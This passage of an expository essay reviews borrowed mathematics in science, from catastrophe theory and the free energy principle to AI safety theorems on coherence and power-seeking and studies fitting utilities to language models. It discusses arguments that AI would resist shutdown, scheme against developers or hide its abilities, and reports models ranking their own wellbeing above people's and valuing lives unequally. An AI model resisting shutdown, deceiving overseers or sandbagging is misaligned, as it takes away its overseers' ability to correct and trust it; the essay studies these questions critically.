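Losada's thresholds were at least specific enough for others to recalculate. Catastrophe theory, which the French mathematician René Thom presented in a 1972 book, offered less precise results about a much wider range of subjects. Thom studied systems that settle at the low points of a potential while outside conditions slowly reshape it. If a low point disappears, the system moves abruptly to another. Thom's theorem implies that when no more than four conditions vary, these changes typically take one of seven basic forms, whatever the system is made of.

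The British mathematician Christopher Zeeman applied one of these forms, the cusp, to subjects from stock market crashes to prison riots. The best-known example, which Zeeman described in *Scientific American* in 1976, is a dog torn between rage and fear. Let x stand for the dog's behaviour, from flight (negative) to attack (positive), and let the potential be

V(x) = x⁴/4 − bx²/2 − ax.

The dog's behaviour is in equilibrium where the slope of V is zero, which means x³ − bx − a = 0. Here a rises with rage and falls with fear, while b rises with both and so measures the conflict between them. When b is negative, each value of a has one equilibrium, and the dog's behaviour changes smoothly with a. When b is positive and 27a² is less than 4b³, there are three equilibria. The outer two are minima of V, and the middle one is a maximum.

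When b = 3, there are three equilibria for a between −2 and 2. A frightened dog starts with a low value of a and retreats. As its rage grows, it keeps retreating until a reaches 2, where the low point at x = −1 disappears and the dog switches to attack at x = 2. If its rage then subsides, it keeps attacking until a falls to −2. Between these two values of a, the dog's behavior depends on whether it was already retreating or attacking, which is called hysteresis. The model also implies that a dog in strong conflict will rarely behave neutrally, since x is never stable between −1 and 1.

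These are recognisable features of animal behaviour, but Zeeman had no measurements of them in dogs. The zoologist Konrad Lorenz had suggested that bared teeth show a dog's rage and flattened ears its fear, and someone could have tried to build measurement scales from these signs. A model of disturbances at Gartree, an English prison, did use records from 1972. Its weak point was the assumption that such records measured the prisoners' "tension" and "alienation".

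In *Catastrophe Theory as Applied to the Social and Biological Sciences* (1978), the mathematicians Hector Sussmann and Raphael Zahler accepted Thom's theorem but rejected most of its applications. They found poor reasoning, far-fetched assumptions and exaggerated claims. Many applications simply assumed that a potential existed, and used variables that nobody knew how to measure.

The theorem also describes behaviour only near a particular point, and only up to a smooth stretching of the scales. It gives no reason to measure the dog's behaviour by x rather than by, say, y = x + x³, and on that scale the jump from −1 to 2 becomes a jump from −2 to 10. If the theorem's assumptions hold, a psychologist can therefore use it to predict the kind of change, but not the size of the jump or the amount of provocation needed to cause it.

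Defenders replied that the critics had judged the whole approach by its weakest examples. Oliva and Capdevielle (1980) accused them of throwing out the baby with the bathwater, a phrase Fredrickson would use three decades later. They had a point about the mathematics, which works well in optics, where it describes, for instance, the bright curves that sunlight makes at the bottom of a swimming pool. Physicists can calculate where those curves should appear because the potential comes from the known laws of light, but the dog model had no such laws to derive its potential from.

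Psychologists could still ask whether behavioural data looked like a cusp. From the late 1970s the statistician Loren Cobb developed a way to do this by adding random noise to the system. Behaviour then spreads out around the low points, and with a suitable scale for the noise, the probability of observing x is proportional to

exp(ax + bx²/2 − x⁴/4).

Researchers make a and b depend on measured variables and estimate from the data how strongly each variable influences them. For the dog, b = 3 and a = 0 would give two equal peaks, at about −1.73 and 1.73.

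The choice of method matters because a popular alternative, based on ordinary regression, can indicate a good fit to a cusp for data that did not come from one (Alexander, Herbert, DeShon and Hanges, 1992). Grasman, van der Maas and Wagenmakers (2009), who wrote software for Cobb's method, recommended comparing the cusp with a straight line and with a steep but continuous S-shaped curve. Even if the cusp fitted better than both, that would not prove that individual dogs switch suddenly between behaviours. Two peaks can also appear because the sample contains two kinds of dog, neither of which ever changes its behaviour, so it helps to look for hysteresis in individuals.

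Jansen and van der Maas (2001) did this with children who had to predict which way a balance scale would tip. Younger children tend to consider only the number of weights on each side, and later they also consider the weights' distance from the centre. Jansen and van der Maas increased and then decreased the difference in distance to see whether children took up the better rule at one point and dropped it at another. They reported evidence of both sudden switches and hysteresis. Their claim is much smaller than Zeeman's and covers only one task, but the data could have contradicted it.

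### The free energy principle

The free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston has developed since the mid-2000s, is more ambitious than the other two theories. Friston claims that anything that keeps itself distinct from its surroundings, from a cell to a brain, behaves as if it were minimising a quantity called variational free energy.

The quantity itself comes from statistics, where it is uncontroversial. Let s be what a system senses and h the hidden causes of s. A generative model p(s, h) gives the probability of each combination, and q(h) is the system's current estimate of the causes. The free energy is the average, over q, of ln q(h) − ln p(s, h). It can be rewritten as

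F = −ln p(s) + KL[q(h) ‖ p(h | s)].

The first term is the surprisal of s, the same measure that psycholinguists apply to words. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the estimate q is from the correct probabilities of the causes given s. This divergence is never negative, so F is at least as large as the surprisal.

For example, someone hears a tap at the window, which could be a visitor or a branch. Before the tap, the probability of a visitor is 0.2 and of a branch 0.8. A visitor would make the sound with probability 0.8 and a branch with probability 0.2. "Visitor and tap" and "branch and tap" then each have probability 0.16, so the tap has probability 0.32 and a surprisal of 1.14, using natural logarithms. If the listener keeps the old estimate of 0.2 for a visitor, F is 1.33. Changing the estimate to 0.5, the correct value given the tap, lowers F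 to 1.14. To lower F further, the listener has to act so as to sense something less surprising. Friston thus uses the same quantity for both perception and action.

Friston borrowed the Markov blanket from the computer scientist Judea Pearl to define the boundary between a system and its surroundings. Let μ be the internal states, η the external states and β the states between them. The states β form a blanket if μ and η are independent once β is known: p(μ, η | β) = p(μ | β) p(η | β). Friston divides the blanket into sensory states, through which the outside influences the inside, and active states, through which the inside influences the outside. The usual example is a cell's membrane.

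An early objection was that a creature trying to avoid surprise should find a dark, silent room and stay there. Friston, Thornton and Clark answered in 2012 that a dark room would be very surprising to a creature whose model leads it to expect food and activity. This removes the objection, but it also means that any behaviour, whether exploring or hiding, can be explained by giving the animal a model that favours it. Cotterell's recipe for surprisal did much the same by choosing probabilities to match whatever readers found difficult. The principle excludes no behaviour unless someone specifies the generative model beforehand.

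Friston largely accepts this. In interviews he has compared the free energy principle to the principle of stationary action in physics, which nobody tests directly either. Physicists use stationary action to derive equations of motion for particular systems, and test those. Neuroscientists can likewise combine the free energy principle with a specific generative model and a specific account of what neurons do, and test the result. The comparison is fair up to a point, but physicists accept stationary action because the equations derived from it were accurate for a great many systems, and the free energy principle has no comparable record. Some of the models associated with the free energy principle also do not need it. Rao and Ballard published an influential model of predictive coding in 1999, before Friston formulated the principle. In their model, the brain passes on only the errors in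 its predictions.

*Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks* (2023), by Isomura, Kotani, Jimbo and Friston, reports one of the most direct tests of the principle. The researchers grew networks of rat neurons on arrays of electrodes and stimulated them with mixtures of two hidden signals. Over many sessions, some neurons came to respond mainly to one signal and some to the other. A model fitted to the early sessions roughly predicted how the connections would change in later ones. Drugs that made the networks more or less excitable disrupted the learning, as the model implied would happen if the drugs altered the networks' prior expectations.

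Predicting later sessions from earlier ones is far more than Losada or Zeeman attempted. But the successful predictions came from a particular model of a small network. Isomura and colleagues had shown earlier that networks of this type can equally be described by familiar rules that strengthen connections between neurons that are active together. A researcher who used those rules and had never heard of free energy could have made the same predictions. If the predictions had failed, the obvious response would have been to change the model and keep the free energy principle.

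Other critics have examined the mathematics of the free energy principle and object that it applies to too few systems. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021) found counterexamples to steps in some of its published derivations. Aguilera, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2022) studied simple linear systems and found that the required conditions hold for only a narrow range of them, which excludes most systems that sense and act on their surroundings asymmetrically, as animals do. Supporters have since revised the derivations. Bruineberg and colleagues (2022) added that a Markov blanket in Pearl's sense is a feature of a statistical model, and that treating it as a physical boundary requires further argument.

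The two complaints concern different versions of the principle. One version is a way of describing behaviour, and it fits any behaviour at all. The other is a theorem about physical systems, whose assumptions can be false, so someone would have to show that brains satisfy them. The dispute continued in 2025, when Madhur Mangalam's *The Myth of the Bayesian Brain* extended the charge of excessive flexibility to the wider idea that brains work by probabilistic inference.

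### A selected sample

These three cases can't be used to estimate how often borrowed mathematics fails. The positivity ratio is famous because it was popular and then collapsed, and catastrophe theory and the free energy principle drew critics because their proponents claimed they could explain so much. Borrowed equations that failed without attracting attention would have left little trace, and people soon stop thinking of the successful ones as borrowed. Few neuroscientists now think of the electrical circuit equations that Hodgkin and Huxley used for the nerve impulse in 1952 as an import from physics. To estimate the failure rate, someone would have to collect every paper of this kind from certain journals and years, as Fawcett and Higginson did with equations in biology, and find out what became of each.

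It is also hard to tell from a single case how much the equations contributed to a paper's spread. Fredrickson and Losada's paper had a cheerful message and a memorable number, and might have spread without any fluid dynamics. Brown and colleagues could not say whether its errors lasted so long because of misplaced trust in peer review, reluctance to challenge powerful people or a lack of critical thinking in the field.

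## What theorems about agents show about real AI systems

Losada and Zeeman had no sound way to connect their symbols to measurements. AI safety researchers have relied on a different kind of mathematics, theorems about idealised agents. No measurement can refute a correct proof, but a theorem covers only the systems that meet its assumptions. Applying a theorem to a real AI system therefore requires the premise that the system meets those assumptions, and most of the disputes below concern that premise.

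### Preferences and expected utility

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the best known of these theorems in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with a probability for each. The expression pX + (1 − p)Z stands for a gamble that gives lottery X with probability p and lottery Z otherwise. The theorem has four axioms:

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
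| Completeness | For any X and Y, the agent finds X at least as good as Y, or Y at least as good as X |
| Transitivity | If X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z |
| Independence | If the agent prefers X to Y, it prefers pX + (1 − p)Z to pY + (1 − p)Z, for any Z and any p between 0 and 1 |
| Continuity | If it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and another mixture is worse |

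An agent's preferences satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms if and only if there is a utility function for which the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

The proof builds the utility function from the agent's own preferences. Suppose the agent prefers an apple to a banana and a banana to a cherry. We assign the apple a utility of 1 and the cherry a utility of 0. The axioms imply that the agent is indifferent between the banana and a gamble on the apple or the cherry at exactly one probability of getting the apple. If that probability is 0.7, the banana has a utility of 0.7. The independence axiom then lets us replace the banana with this gamble wherever it appears. An even chance of a banana or a cherry becomes a 0.35 chance of an apple and a cherry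 otherwise, so the agent would prefer a gamble with a 0.4 chance of an apple and a cherry otherwise.

The theorem gives no reason to have such preferences. Money-pump arguments are meant to provide one. Imagine an agent that breaks transitivity by preferring apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, each strongly enough to pay a cent for the better fruit. It starts with a banana and pays a cent to swap it for an apple, another to swap the apple for a cherry, and a third to swap the cherry for a banana. It now has a banana again and three cents less. The argument needs premises that the axioms don't contain, such as that someone will offer these trades and that the agent won't foresee the loss and refuse the first one.

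Writers on AI safety combined the theorem and the money pump into a "coherence argument". They reasoned that an agent that does not maximise expected utility is liable to pursue a dominated strategy, one that is worse than some alternative in a respect the agent cares about and better in none. They argued that a sufficiently advanced AI would not do that, so it would maximise expected utility. Many then predicted that it would pursue goals, gather resources and resist being switched off.

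### A utility function for any behaviour

In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), Shah objected to the last step. A policy is a rule that determines what an agent does after any history of events. For any policy, we can define a function U(h, a) that equals 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows the policy scores 1 at every step. Any other behaviour scores less over the same number of steps, so the agent perfectly maximises U.

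The construction works even for the agent that paid three cents to get its banana back, because we can define each of those trades as a success. A robot that only twitches also maximises a utility function of this kind. The construction resembles Cotterell's recipe for surprisal.

As Shah points out, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem still has content. Most of its axioms concern lotteries, and an agent's choices between lotteries can violate them. But an observer who sees only one history unfold in a predictable world can always explain the agent's behavior by supposing that it ranks that history first. The theorem can rule out some observed behavior once someone specifies what counts as an outcome. The agent's circular trades are a mistake if it cares only about fruit and money, but they need not be if it may also care about the trades themselves. The argument therefore needs the further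 premise that an advanced AI will care about a limited range of outcomes, which the axioms don't imply.

Defenders can argue for that premise in several ways. In reinforcement learning, developers train a system by rewarding good results, and a system that kept making circular trades would score badly, so training should remove that tendency. Defenders can also argue that we would learn something from a short utility function that predicted a system's behaviour, whereas one that lists every action is about as long as a full description of that behaviour. Both are good reasons to expect some goal-directedness, but they rest on facts about training and standards of explanation, and would be just as good without the theorem.

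Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defended a weaker conclusion than the original. On this view, an agent whose preferences work against each other wastes effort, which creates pressure to change. Experimenters would have to find out how strong that pressure is in a trained network. Another reply, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, called Shah's argument technically sound but argued that it overlooked an important connection between the axioms and goals. A post called *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) broadly agreed with Shah but treated the issue as more complex. Shah had denied that a system's intelligence is enough to infer that it is goal-directed, but not that people might build goal-directed systems.

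### Whether the cited theorems exist

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, attacked the first step of the argument. Thornley went through the theorems that people cited and found none which states that agents must maximise expected utility or risk a dominated strategy. The von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage and Bolker–Jeffrey theorems do not mention dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments involve guaranteed losses from a set of bets, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated policies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

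Thornley most doubts the completeness axiom. An agent may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album, and still have none if someone adds a dollar to the egg. An indifferent agent would prefer the egg with the dollar. Thornley calls a lack of preference that persists despite the dollar a preferential gap, and an agent with such gaps can't be represented as maximising expected utility.

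There is a money pump for this case too. The agent prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone, but has a gap between the album and each of them. It might swap the egg and dollar for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, and end up a dollar worse off than if it had never traded. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up the egg and dollar, it would then refuse the egg alone and keep the album. This never requires it to act against a preference, because it has none between the album and the egg alone.

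The proof that this always works assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades are coming, and that it can reason backwards from later choices to earlier ones. Thornley thinks that an agent without this knowledge or ability could blame its losses on ignorance instead of its preferences. That is a reasonable reply to the charge that the preferences are irrational, but it is less reassuring about how real AI systems will behave, since they rarely know all their future options.

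Some defenders objected to Thornley's definition of "coherence theorem". They had used the term loosely, for any result showing that an agent which avoids some kind of self-defeating behaviour has some kind of consistency, and several of the cited theorems fit that description. John Wentworth and David Lorell made a more substantial reply in 2023, arguing that an agent with preferential gaps can often do better by its own standards if it commits in advance to a rule for trading the options off, and that such commitments tend to make its preferences complete. Thornley's own policy has a limited version of this effect, since an agent that has given up A treats B as better than A− from then on.

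None of this affects the money pump argument against circular preferences. Thornley's criticism implies that an agent can avoid obvious losses without maximising expected utility, and a developer might even want such an agent. Thornley has since proposed deliberately training agents to have preferential gaps, so that they will not use resources to prevent a shutdown. Experiments are needed to determine whether the utilities that researchers fit to language models' answers predict what those models do.

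### Most reward functions favour more options

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, final version 2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to prove one of the predictions that others had drawn from coherence. They used a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, the actions available in each, and probabilities of moving between states that depend only on the current state and action. A reward function gives each state a number. A policy is optimal if it collects as much reward as possible, with later rewards usually discounted.

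Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate the idea with a simplified Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost catches it and the game ends. If it goes right, it can finish at either a cherry or an apple. Suppose that only the final state matters and that the three endings are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. There are six ways to assign these rewards:

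| Caught | Cherry | Apple | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Right |

Going right is best in four of the six cases. Whatever the particular numbers, if being caught has the highest reward, exchanging its reward with the cherry's or the apple's makes survival optimal. Each reward function that makes being caught optimal therefore corresponds to two that make survival optimal, or to 100 if there are 100 ways to survive.

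Turner and colleagues prove more general results by the same kind of exchange. Suppose the futures available after one action contain a copy of those available after another, with different states in the corresponding places. Then, under some further conditions, at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the first action as favour the second. They also show that, for agents that maximise long-run average reward, most rearrangements favour avoiding any particular dead end. If designers represent shutdown as a dead end, most reward functions make avoiding shutdown optimal for these agents.

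They define the power of a state s as the average reward the agent could obtain from there, over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here γ is the discount factor, between 0 and 1, R(s) is the reward in the current state, and V* is the best total discounted reward the agent can achieve. E is the average over reward functions, and the fraction in front rescales the total to a reward per step. If the rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can stay put or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

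An agent can be optimal without seeking power, because gaining power can be a detour. Turner and colleagues describe a small environment where one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, but the first action is optimal for only a third of random reward functions.

### What "most" leaves open

These theorems count rearrangements of a reward function, but developers do not choose rewards by shuffling them. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward. If designers want a robot that shuts down when asked, and can reliably choose a reward that produces this behavior, it matters little that few rearrangements do. The count is more worrying if designers' mistakes are as random as a shuffle.

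It also matters what the rewards can depend on. In the Pac-Man example, they depended only on the ending. If they could also depend on which of two buttons the player presses after the ghost catches Pac-Man, the left branch would have two endings as well, and each first move would be best for half of the reward functions. Shah's utility functions allow distinctions of this kind everywhere. People do seldom reward useless button presses, but this is another fact about how people train AI that the theorem assumes.

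The third gap, and probably the widest, is between an optimal policy and a trained network. An optimal policy is the best of all possible courses of action. Training starts with mostly random weights and adjusts them a little at a time, using situations the network has encountered. The outcome depends on the network's design, the order of its experience and how well it explores, so it may be far from optimal for the reward its developers used. Turner and colleagues stated that their results cover only optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, and do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. They still expected the main conclusions to generalise, and wrote that agents maximising average reward would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could.

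### Turner's second thoughts

The 2022 paper drops the requirement of optimality. Turner and Tadepalli consider any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and produces a decision. They call it retargetable from outcomes A to outcomes B if, whenever a setting leads to A, rearranging that setting leads to B. If n different rearrangements always work and never produce the same new setting twice, then at least n times as many settings lead to B as lead to A. The proof matches each setting that leads to A with n separate settings that lead to B, using the same kind of matching as the Pac-Man table.

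The definition covers a wide range of procedures, including some that do not aim at power. A program that ignores the rewards and picks one of Pac-Man's three endings at random satisfies the definition and survives two times out of three, although a program that always goes left does not satisfy it. So the statement that retargetable systems "tend to seek power" describes how often certain outcomes occur and does not imply that the systems have a motive.

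Whether a real training procedure is retargetable depends partly on how capable it is. Turner and Tadepalli discuss *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which a player explores rooms full of traps and treasure. An early learning algorithm called DQN never got out of the first room, so changing the rewards for items elsewhere could not lead it out. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms might stay in the first room for a key worth more than a sword elsewhere, and leave to fetch the sword if someone swapped their values. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms will be more retargetable, and that advanced ones will, for most rewards, produce agents that seek power. An experimenter could test the first part of this on a small scale by training the same network many times with rearranged rewards and counting the results.

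Turner (2024), in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, was much harsher about this work. Turner had come to see reward mainly as a tool for controlling how strongly training adjusts a network, and saw no good reason to assume that the network would try to maximise it. Turner blamed that assumption for misdirecting thousands of hours of Turner's own research into power-seeking theorems. A footnote names both papers and implies that they made "irrelevant counting arguments."

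The essay includes a useful argument, which Turner takes from Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, against predicting what a network will learn by counting the functions that fit its training data. If a network is trained on some of the possible additions of two four-digit numbers, almost all the functions that give the right answers on those examples give wrong answers on the rest. The count therefore suggests that the network will fail on new sums, but in practice networks often learn to add. Counting is a poor guide here because it ignores that training is more likely to produce some functions than others.

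Turner was mainly criticizing the argument that language models will come to hide their aims and scheme against their developers even if no one trains them to pursue goals. The essay explicitly excludes systems trained to be autonomous agents, and Turner agreed in a comment that such training could be dangerous. That exception covers more systems than it did in 2024, because developers now train many models to carry out long tasks. The criticism doesn't affect the proofs, but it removes a reason to think they describe trained networks.

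Others have tried to replace that reason with a better one. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, considered all the goals consistent with the rewards a network received in training. They assumed that the network learns one of these goals at random, and proved that under some simplifying conditions it will probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. This is closer to a real system because the training data limits the possible goals. However, choosing at random among the remaining goals is the same sort of counting that fails for addition. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, sets out five challenges to theorems of this type, including Krakovna and Kramar's.

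### One behaviour, many goals

Even if a system has goals, its behaviour alone cannot establish what they are. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They were writing mainly about people, who often fail to do what they want, but the mathematics applies to any agent.

An agent can be modelled as a reward function R, which describes what it wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into behaviour. If the observed policy is π, the two must satisfy p(R) = π. Suppose a person always chooses cake over salad. They may want cake and plan well, want salad and plan so badly that they always do the opposite of what would satisfy them, or want nothing and choose cake from habit. All three accounts predict the same choices in every situation, so more observations would not distinguish them.

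The general proof pairs any reward function with a planner that ignores that function and always outputs the observed policy π. The pair reproduces the behaviour exactly, so every reward function is compatible with every policy.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out these silly ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of a pair, made up of a planner and a reward function, by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Running the planner on the reward function gives the policy π, so no pair that reproduces π can be much simpler than π alone. Two silly pairs need a program only slightly longer than the one for π. In one, the planner ignores the reward function and always outputs π. In the other, the planner picks the most rewarding action, and the reward is 1 for whatever π does and 0 for everything else. Up to a fixed number of extra symbols,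 which depends on the programming language, these pairs are as simple as any explanation can be.

Simplicity also can't separate a sensible pair of planner and reward function from its opposite. Suppose the sign of every reward is reversed, and the planner reverses it back before doing anything else. The new pair takes a few more symbols to describe and produces the same behaviour, but it implies that the person wants the opposite of what the first pair implies.

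Engineers who estimate rewards from behaviour avoid this problem by fixing the planner in advance. They commonly assume that people choose each option with a probability proportional to e^(βR), where R is the option's reward and β measures how reliably people pick what they want. If someone chooses cake over salad on 73% of evenings, then β times the difference in reward between cake and salad is about 1. The difference is 1 if β = 1, 0.5 if β = 2, and −1 if β = −1, which would mean the person prefers salad but usually chooses cake. If we assume that β is positive and the same for all the person's choices, the data determine which rewards are higher and the relative sizes of the differences.

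That is a measurement assumption, and it is plausible for many everyday choices. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it has to come from somewhere other than the behaviour. For people, we rely on what they say they want, the regret they show afterwards and our general knowledge of human mistakes. These sources are less reliable for AI systems, which may have learned to say whatever their developers reward. When a model fails a test, we cannot tell from the score alone whether it lacks the ability to pass or has the ability and some reason not to use it.

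### Matching a network to an algorithm

Looking inside the network should help, since a researcher could try to find the planner and the reward directly. The researcher would need a way to show that the network carries out one algorithm and not another. Many researchers use causal abstraction, in which an algorithm describes a network if changes to the algorithm's variables have the same effects as corresponding changes inside the network.

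Suppose a network must decide whether two pairs of shapes are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. A natural algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. To test whether the network works this way, a researcher looks for the part of its internal state that stores whether the first pair matches. They run the network on two inputs, copy that part from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The proportion of correct predictions is called the interchange-intervention accuracy.

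The variable may be spread across several units, so the researcher also needs a map from the network's state to the algorithm's variables. Most studies use linear maps, which pick out directions in the space of activations. Sutter, Minder, Hofmann and Pimentel (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be any reversible function, almost any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm that gives the same answers on the task.

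They assume that different inputs lead to different states in every layer, that every possible output can be reached from each layer, and that the layers have enough room for the algorithm's variables. Under these conditions, a sufficiently flexible map can recover the whole input from a layer, compute the algorithm's variables from it, and translate any change to those variables back into a state that leads to the right output. The map can therefore perform the entire computation that the researcher then attributes to the network.

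Every intervention on a layer can work as it would if the layer had computed XOR, even when the layer has only copied its input. For example, a layer might copy two input bits, a and b, and leave later layers to compute their XOR, which is 1 if the bits differ. The map (a, b) → (XOR of a and b, a) is reversible, because a and the XOR together determine b. If we apply this map, set the first entry to 0 or 1, and translate back, the later layers output the value we set. A linear map cannot do this, because no weighted sum of a and b separates the cases (0, 1) and (1, 0) from (0, 0) and (1, 1).

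In one experiment, Sutter and colleagues used language models with random weights, which could not correctly complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is Mary. With flexible maps, the models still reached an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100%. The ambiguity that Méloux and colleagues found in tiny networks therefore extends to much larger models.

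Researchers can make the claim that a network uses a particular algorithm testable again by restricting the map between the algorithm and the network. If the map must be linear, the claim can fail, as the XOR example shows, but researchers must then assume that the network stores its variables along straight directions. A linear map will miss a variable that the network stores nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because they know of no principled way to decide how flexible the map should be.

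Researchers can apply some practical restrictions without a full answer. They can choose the type of map before they see the results and report how accuracy changes as they make it more flexible. They can fit the map on some inputs and test it on others that contain new names or shapes, so that it can't succeed just by memorising the right translations. As a baseline, they can fit the same type of map to a copy of the network with random weights.

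## Whether fitted utility functions predict what language models do

No coherence theorem guarantees that a capable system maximises utility, so researchers must test whether a language model behaves as if it does. They can ask a model to choose between many pairs of outcomes, fit a utility function to its choices, and see what else the function predicts. So far, these functions have predicted further answers of the same kind very well, but they have not predicted how well a model works when someone offers it an outcome it ranks highly.

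### From choices to utilities

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak", "Global poverty rates decline by 10%" and "An asteroid impacts Earth causing global devastation". They showed each of 23 language models two outcomes at a time, asked which implied state of the world it would prefer, and told it to reply only "A" or "B". They collected ten answers in each order, because order can affect the answer. If a model chose the kayak in 15 of the 20 answers, they recorded a 75% preference for it.

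They turned these percentages into utilities with a model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1927. In Thurstone's model, the utility of an outcome varies from one occasion to the next. It follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the chooser picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. The difference between two such utilities is also normally distributed, so the probability of choosing x over y is

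P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

Suppose two outcomes each have a standard deviation of 1 and their means are one unit apart. The difference between them then has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. Since 1/1.41 is about 0.71 and Φ(0.71) is about 0.76, the chooser picks the outcome with the higher mean about 76% of the time. If the means are two units apart, it does so about 92% of the time. Doubling every mean and standard deviation would leave all the probabilities unchanged, so a utility of 2 can be interpreted only relative to the other means and the standard deviations.

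This model has a mean and a standard deviation for each outcome, so 500 outcomes give it 1,000 free parameters. A good fit to the choices would therefore prove little, and Mazeika and colleagues judged the utilities by how well they predicted held-out pairs. By default, their procedure samples roughly 9,000 of the 124,750 possible pairs, concentrating on those whose order is still uncertain.

### Coherent answers

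For GPT-4o, the fitted utilities predicted the preferred outcome in 92.0% of held-out pairs. As a random baseline, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the same utility model to coin flips and got 50.3%. Accuracy tended to be higher for language models that scored better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Circular preferences appeared in less than 1% of the triples of outcomes sampled from the largest models, compared with the quarter expected if the direction of each preference were random.

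Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at its expected utility. In a large model, a probe could estimate the utilities from the activations almost as accurately as the fit to the model's choices did, but in a small model it did little better than chance. Mazeika and colleagues concluded from results like these that AI systems "are acquiring their own goals and values".

The comparison with coin flips shows that the coherence is not due to chance, but chance is a weak baseline. A program that always chose the outcome with more cheerful words would never produce a cycle, and Thurstone's model would predict its held-out choices almost perfectly. The same procedure would fit "utilities" to a model's answers about which of two cities has more people. A model that answered accurately would do so very coherently without preferring any city. Coherence therefore shows that a model ranks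 outcomes consistently, but not what the ranking is based on or whether it affects anything else the model does.

Close comparisons are harder to interpret. When GPT-4o had no clear favourite, it often answered "A" whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". Averaging over the two orders turns such answers into a preference of 50%. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this habit as a way of expressing indifference, and report that averaging makes the utilities better at predicting held-out choices. But averaging would also help if models were simply biased towards one letter on close questions, because it would cancel the bias. There is also little evidence for the bell curve itself, because models often answer forced choices almost deterministically, and probabilities near 0 or 1 provide little information about how far apart two means are.

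### Exchange rates between lives

The best-known results are "exchange rates" between human lives. Here the outcomes were different numbers of people from various countries being saved from terminal illness. For each country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utilities,

U(N) = a ln N + b,

where N is the number of people saved. They then calculated how many people from one country had the same utility as one person from another. For GPT-4o, about ten Americans equalled one Japanese person. A similar analysis of wellbeing placed GPT-4o's own above that of a middle-class American.

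In October 2025, Arctotherium's *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated* repeated the exercise with a similar method and found only one roughly egalitarian model. It also pointed out a larger gap in the original results for GPT-4o, about twenty to one between Nigerians and Americans.

These ratios magnify small differences in utility because of the logarithm. Suppose a is 0.5 for both countries and b is 1.15 higher for Japan. One Japanese person then equals N Americans when 0.5 ln N = 1.15, which gives N ≈ 10. If the gap in b were half as large, N would be about 3. With standard deviations of 1, that would take only a modest change in the model's answers, from choosing one Japanese person over one American 79% of the time to doing so 66% of the time.

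Rewording the question also had a large effect on the exchange rates between lives. One critic argued that models may treat the two options as news and choose the more welcome one. A person might be happier to hear that they will receive $30 than that a stranger has recovered from an illness, yet still be unwilling to let the stranger die for $30. The critic reran part of the experiment with both the original wording and a new wording that said one group would be saved and the other would die. The original wording gave a rate of about 6.2 American lives to one Japanese life, and the new wording gave about 1.7. The rate between Christians and atheists fell from 5.9 to 1.4.

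The lead author replied that the questions were meant to compare states of the world implied by a piece of news, and that spelling out the deaths describes different states, so the utilities could differ. Adding only that the people "would otherwise die" had barely changed the sizes of the utilities. The lead author also accepted that models do not have one utility function for all situations, and said that letting them reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to 1.

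This defends the measurements, but not the statement in *Utility Engineering* that GPT-4o is "willing to trade off" American lives for Japanese ones. In a trade, saving one group means losing the other. The ratios shrank when the question made that explicit.

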